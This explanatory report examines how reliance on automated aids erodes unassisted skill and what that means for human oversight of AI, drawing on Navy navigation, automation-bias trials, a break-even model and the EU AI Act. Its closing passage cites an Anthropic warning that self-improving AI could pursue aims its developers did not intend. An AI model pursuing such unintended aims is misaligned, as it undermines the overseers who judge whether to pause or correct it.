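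Alternatively, an organisation can keep a few specialists in practice and let everyone else rely on the aid. This limits the output it gives up, but it needs enough specialists to cover an outage until others are trained. Gan and Gan show why a promise to retrain people is not enough. Suppose an organisation needs ten people's worth of a skill, loses 10% of what it has each month, and takes four months to train anyone new. If it starts an outage with exactly ten, it will be down to 7.3 (10 × 0.9³) in the fourth month, before the trainees are ready. To have at least ten throughout, it has to start with 14 (13.7 rounded up).

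Gan and Gan also use a simulation to estimate the cost of ensuring that staff can always catch at least half of all errors without their automated checker. For organisations with weaker checkers, this cost nothing extra because their staff kept enough skill anyway. For the organisation with the best checker, it raised the total cost of training, practice and errors by about 15%. The percentage depends on invented inputs, but it illustrates that maintaining unassisted skill can be most expensive where the checker is so good that staff seem to have little need for that skill.

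No trial has compared keeping a reserve of specialists with training everyone. The Finnish firm's experience suggests that one specialist is too few, since its key user left just when the firm needed that person most.

### How the US Navy brought back celestial navigation

The Navy's revival of celestial navigation relied on specialists and scheduled practice. The skill had declined in stages. In the mid-1990s, the Navy stopped inspecting ships for it and removed it from the exams for quartermasters, the sailors who help navigate, according to Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. Later, officers needed time to learn the Voyage Management System, an electronic chart that tracks the ship by GPS and radar. "We don't have infinite training time available," the admiral in charge of training told Michigan Public.

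The Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation to ship navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy four years later, and the Los Angeles Times reported that enlisted sailors would be next. The Navy could draw on people who had kept the skill. On the USS Bonhomme Richard, the only quartermaster who had learned it in a classroom, a master chief with more than 25 years' service, taught the others. gCaptain describes cadets from the Merchant Marine Academy joining a Navy destroyer.

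Navigators who are taught celestial navigation don't always practice it. Since 2015, Navy rules have required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) reports that Walter O'Donnell, who teaches the Navy's course for ship navigators, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done a day's work, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that it was the first part of the job they dropped when they had too much paperwork.

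The most informative test of unassisted navigation took place in February 2022, when the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California without electronic navigation on the bridge. Caroline Stanton Chlaupek, the ship's navigator, had prepared the crew with classes and then with practice on two earlier ocean crossings, when they could check their positions against GPS. During the test, sailors in another room tracked the ship by GPS and had orders to step in if it strayed 10 miles from its course.

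They never had to. The ship was 5 miles off course on the first day and stayed within 2 miles after that. Clouds twice left the two navigators without a position for more than 15 hours. Both had to be on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the calculations alone took three to four. A 5-mile error is tolerable in mid-ocean while a crew gets used to working without GPS, but near a coast it could put the ship aground.

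The Navy has since expanded its training. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the course for ship navigators, which also covers electronic systems, grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven. Ships must now practise celestial navigation whenever they cross an ocean. Graduation and pass rates among enlisted sailors rose by 17%, and O'Donnell says crews brag about navigating 3,000 miles without GPS.

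These results show that the Navy can restore the skill on at least some ships, but not how well a typical crew would manage. A higher pass rate measures performance at the end of a course, not after a year of administrative work at sea. The Essex had months to prepare, an unusually committed navigator, and one of the Navy's leading instructors aboard. In the U.S. Navy's account, O'Donnell says the ship would not have been ready if the navigator had given in to her administrative burdens.

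The Navy could measure unassisted ability by repeating the Essex test on randomly chosen ships at short notice, with the same safeguards. It has already done something similar for ship handling, using simulators at its main bases to check the officers who take charge of the bridge (U.S. Navy, *Surface Warfare*, 2018).

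## What follows for human oversight of AI?

The navigators on the USS Essex only had to find the ship's position without electronics, and a second team could check their results. Someone who oversees an AI system may have to perform the task in its place, judge whether its output is right, and decide when to stop it. These take different abilities, and practice at one may do little to improve the others.

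### Performing, judging and stopping

The Finnish accountants had to perform the task once their program was gone, which took knowledge of every step.

Judging output can take less skill than producing it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on interviews with 53 of the company's engineers and researchers about working with its AI model, Claude. A security engineer said that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer. The security engineer needed experience to see the danger, but didn't have to write a better solution.

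An overseer deciding whether to stop a system needs evidence from many cases. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later check against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor sees alerts one patient at a time, so even an excellent diagnostician could not have worked out these error rates at the bedside. A hospital needed someone with the records of thousands of patients, enough knowledge of statistics to interpret them, and the authority to switch the model off.

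The abilities to perform a task, judge the result and stop the system may fade at different rates, but there is little direct evidence. Casner's pilots could still fly by hand but had trouble keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults, which suggests that judging can fade faster than performing. However, people usually recognise more than they can recall, which should help anyone who only has to spot a mistake. The ability to stop a system may hardly fade if the organisation writes down in advance which error rate should trigger a shutdown, although staff who have never carried out a shutdown could easily forget the procedure.

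An organisation that can no longer do the work itself also loses some of its freedom to stop the AI. Suppose an AI system normally gets 90% of cases right but deteriorates to 65% (all numbers here are invented). Staff who would get 75% right on their own should stop it. If their unassisted performance has fallen to 55%, stopping it would make matters worse, so they have to keep using a system they know is faulty while someone repairs it.

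### Following bad advice

Overseers who have lost no skill can also fail by relying too much on the AI and following its wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias. Switching the AI off ends this problem at once, whereas lost skill becomes visible only when the AI is off. Lost skill lowers U1, while following wrong advice lowers A when the AI is wrong, sometimes to below U0. Tsipursky (2026) draws the same distinction in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* and illustrates it with a trial of management consultants.

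That trial, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half of them did 18 tasks chosen to suit GPT-4, such as proposing a new shoe and planning its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

The other 373 consultants got a problem that the researchers had designed to be hard for GPT-4. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in notes from interviews with company insiders, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had only GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and training in how to write prompts for it. The difference between the two AI groups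 could be chance (p ≈ 0.08 by a rough calculation), but there is no sign that the training helped. The paper's abstract describes AI users as 19% less likely to be right, but the gap is 19 percentage points, a relative drop of about 23%.

These consultants had all just worked on a similar problem without AI, and chance decided who got GPT-4 for the next one, so the AI users had not lost a skill. A manager would have had trouble spotting the weaker recommendations by reading them, because graders rated the AI users' answers as more coherent (7.3 and 6.9, against 5.9 without AI). The trial shows what can happen when a model is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often current models are wrong, because the researchers used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and chose a problem it would fail.

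*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to look at the suggestions.

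Physicians who received suggestions with the errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these scores cover all six cases and only the three flawed suggestions lowered them, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those three cases.

As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm. It also compared wrong advice with sound advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap could therefore come from not getting sound advice, and the physicians may have done no worse than they would have alone.

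Other studies did compare people's work with AI to their own unaided work. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

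| People | Compared with | Correct in the comparison | Correct with wrong or missing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | No AI | 84.5% | 60% to 70.6% |
| Physicians trained in AI | Sound advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Breast-screening readers | No AI | 71% | 39% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Sound advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Sound advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |

In the radiology experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The more experienced ones were harder to mislead, so keeping overseers skilled probably helps. But even the most experienced lost nearly half of their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. The simulated AI was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use. The eye-tracking study also used an unusually high share of errors. Readers might follow a more reliable system even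 more readily, or they might have more attention to spare for its few mistakes.

People defer more when an answer is harder for them to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can check a box on an image by looking inside it, but checking a fluent diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. Explanations from the AI don't reliably solve this, and the review notes that they can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The problem isn't specific to machines. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

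### When does assistance pay on average?

A simple model shows how often an aid has to work to make up for the skill it costs. Let *a* be its availability, the share of cases in which it works. People perform at A when it works and at U1 when it does not, so their average performance is aA + (1 − a)U1. This is better than never having had the aid (U0) if

a(A − U0) > (1 − a)(U0 − U1)

The left side is the gain while the aid works, and the right side is the loss while it doesn't. Solving for *a* gives

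a > (U0 − U1) / (A − U1)

Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, 35% with it and 22% after losing it. The first and last figures are close to those in the Polish study, and the gain of 7 points is close to the average in randomised trials. Assistance then raises the overall detection rate above its level before AI if *a*, the share of procedures done with AI, exceeds 6/13, or about 46%.

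| Availability | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 34.9% |
| 90% | 33.7% |
| 46% | 28.0% |
| 25% | 25.3% |

An aid that worked only half the time would still raise the average. At 99% availability, the aid raises it by 6.9 percentage points, while the lost skill lowers it by 0.06 points.

The result depends more on A than on *a*. Even on days with AI, the Polish doctors' detection rate was lower than before they had it. If AI caused that drop, no level of availability would have been high enough. The result also depends on what people would have achieved without the aid. If the doctors would have improved to 30% by then, U* replaces U0 and the threshold rises to 8/13, or 62%.

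Most commercial software works far more than 62% of the time, so if an aid helps, its average performance gives an organisation little reason to preserve unassisted skill. The reasons have to come from how the aid's failures are distributed.

### What the average hides

The model counts every case equally, but an aid may fail on the hardest or most dangerous ones. Suppose that a mistake during a failure does *w* times as much harm as an ordinary one. The aid does more harm than good if

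w > a(A − U0) / [(1 − a)(U0 − U1)]

With the same detection rates, *w* would have to exceed 22 at 95% availability and about 115 at 99%. Such weights are implausible for a missed polyp, since most polyps never become cancer and a later examination may find them. They are plausible in a cockpit, where one mishandled failure can kill everyone aboard and, as Bainbridge argued, a pilot may have to take over because something has already gone wrong. People may also have lost more skill on hard cases than on easy ones, a difference the model cannot represent because it uses a single value for U1.

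Failures can also happen at many sites at once. If a hundred hospitals each lose their AI on 1% of days and the failures are independent, about one hospital is without AI on a typical day, and it can send urgent patients to the others. If all hundred rent the same model from one provider, they may all lose it on the same three or four days a year. Average availability is 99% in both cases, but in a shared outage no nearby hospital can help. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a shared outage, since it affected every user on the same day.

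The most serious gap in the model is that it assumes people know when the aid has failed. If they don't, they keep following it and may perform worse than U1. In the eye-tracking study, detection fell by 45% when the AI missed a cancer. A similar relative fall from 28% would leave the doctors in the example at about 15% and raise the break-even availability from 46% to 65%. A 65% threshold still looks easy to meet, but nobody can calculate the availability of a system whose failures go unnoticed. Hospitals using the sepsis model could have counted the hours it was running, but not the share of cases in which it helped.

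Unassisted skill isn't enough to solve this problem, because a doctor who could do the work well alone may still follow the AI. Someone has to compare the AI's output with what later happened to the patients. Hospitals that share a model could detect a fault sooner by pooling these comparisons, since one hospital might see too few cases to be sure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for overseeing "high-risk" AI, a category that includes most AI-enabled medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to override the system or stop it in a safe state.

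The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to monitor how the systems operate. Deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to believe it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties cover judging and stopping the system. An overseer may also decide not to use it, but neither article requires anyone to stay able to do the task without it, or requires the deployer to make sure that someone can. A lawyer could reasonably argue that "necessary competence" includes enough unaided skill to recognise a wrong answer, so that a hospital whose doctors had lost this skill would be in breach. But the article sets no standard for unaided performance and no schedule for testing it.

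The Act comes closest in its rule on systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement may not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 26 leaves deployers' other legal duties in place, so a European airline must still check its pilots' proficiency, whatever AI it installs. Rules that maintain unassisted competence therefore come from the regulators of particular professions, and the Act does not create such a rule for professions that lack one.

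The duty concerning automation bias may also achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty would be difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The trial in Pakistan also raises doubt, because its physicians had studied how to evaluate AI output and still did worse when it was wrong.

None of this applies yet, and the EU has postponed the parts of the Act that contain both articles (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

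The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies. It also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

### Should people keep the skill?

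Since the law leaves the question open, organisations have to decide whether to keep their overseers able to do the work. The case for doing so is that skilled people are harder to mislead, can take over in situations nobody planned for, and give the organisation a real choice about stopping the AI. Some of Anthropic's staff told the company they worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code.

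The main objection to preserving unaided skills is that people give up more by working without the aid as it improves. Deseret News (2025) ran an opinion piece asking whether the loss of basic skills matters if people get more work done with better results. It compares today's workers to 19th-century textile artisans, who were demoralised when their hard-won skill lost its value, although cloth was still made. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* similarly argues that people should move towards specifying, verifying and overseeing the work, and that the human role "must be redesigned rather than defended".

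This is persuasive for skills that nobody will need again, but organisations can misjudge which skills those are, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation. People may also need the skill they are giving up to verify the AI's work. An organisation that accepts the loss therefore needs some other protection, and supporters of this approach can point to several.

A second system can check the main one. If each gets 5% of cases wrong and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). But models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. If the second system is wrong in a fifth of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 1% of cases, four times as many. An organisation would have to measure this overlap, because buying from two suppliers does not guarantee that the systems' errors are unrelated.

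In formal checking, a computer verifies a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program or be able to write it themselves. However, people still have to write the right specification. A proof that the Finnish firm's new accounting system matched its plans would not have revealed the function that the plans left out. Much work also has no precise specification, so nobody can prove mathematically that, for example, a consultant has recommended the right brand.

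Safe shutdown requires designing the work so that it can wait. A company can usually stop an AI coding assistant and keep running its existing software. But an airline can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, and switching off a brain stimulator may endanger the patient. When work can't stop safely, a person or another system has to take over immediately.

A small trained reserve is a compromise. Its members can investigate suspicious output and fill in during an outage, but there are too few of them if many sites lose the AI at once. Suppose the hundred hospitals with 99% availability keep enough specialists between them to cover five hospitals. If outages are independent, more than five hospitals need help on about one day every five years. If all hundred lose the AI together, the reserve can still cover only five. It would then have to treat the most urgent patients and let the others wait,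 so the size of a reserve should depend on how much of the work is urgent.

### Where AI is already ahead of people

In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked on six complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The last figure comes from a secondary analysis, and written cases leave out much of a doctor's job. If these results held in practice, preserving doctors' skill would provide a fallback that scores 74%, compared with 92% for GPT-4 alone. That fallback would still be useful in an outage, when the alternative may be no diagnosis.

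The case for having a doctor approve every diagnosis is weaker, because a person who is less accurate than the AI will often overrule it when it is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, although most of those experiments used older and simpler systems. Where AI is clearly more accurate, a hospital would probably catch more errors by tracking patients' outcomes and comparing independent systems, with doctors investigating the disagreements.

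In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of it. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check, and they kept most design decisions for themselves. One engineer compared their growing reliance on Claude to using Google Maps, first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually even for the daily commute. These are people's own impressions, and nobody tested how well they could program without Claude.

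Claude's share has since grown. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on a company document from June 2026, and The Decoder puts the share at over 90%. Claude writes four lines for every human line at 80% and nine at 90%, so an engineer checking all of it would spend far more effort reading code than writing it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, from users in many occupations. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

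Expertise is thus still useful, but it may be hard to maintain by working this way. People who decide what to build practice planning but get little practice at finding faults in the details, the skill in which AI users fell furthest behind in the Trio trial. Planning may not remain a human strength either. The Next Web describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

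Keeping every engineer in practice would be very expensive at such a company, because the more time Claude saves, the more output the company loses for each hour of unaided practice. Redundancy suits software better than it suits most work, because engineers can run automated tests, formally prove some properties and revert to an earlier version. But if one copy of Claude reviews code that another copy wrote, the two may share blind spots. A reserve of engineers who regularly write and inspect code unaided could examine the most critical parts, including the tests and specifications on which the other checks depend. Combining these checks with such a reserve looks more realistic than asking every engineer to stay able to do everything, although no company has published a test of this approach.

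Keeping everyone competent is easier to justify among pilots and endoscopists, whose work cannot always wait for a specialist and who still do it reasonably well unassisted.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June document also says that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Such a pause would be safer than switching off an autopilot, because people could go on using existing models. But the document warns that if AI systems come to improve themselves without human help, rare cases of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, could become more frequent and less well understood. People would then find it harder to judge whether to pause, just as the decision became more urgent.
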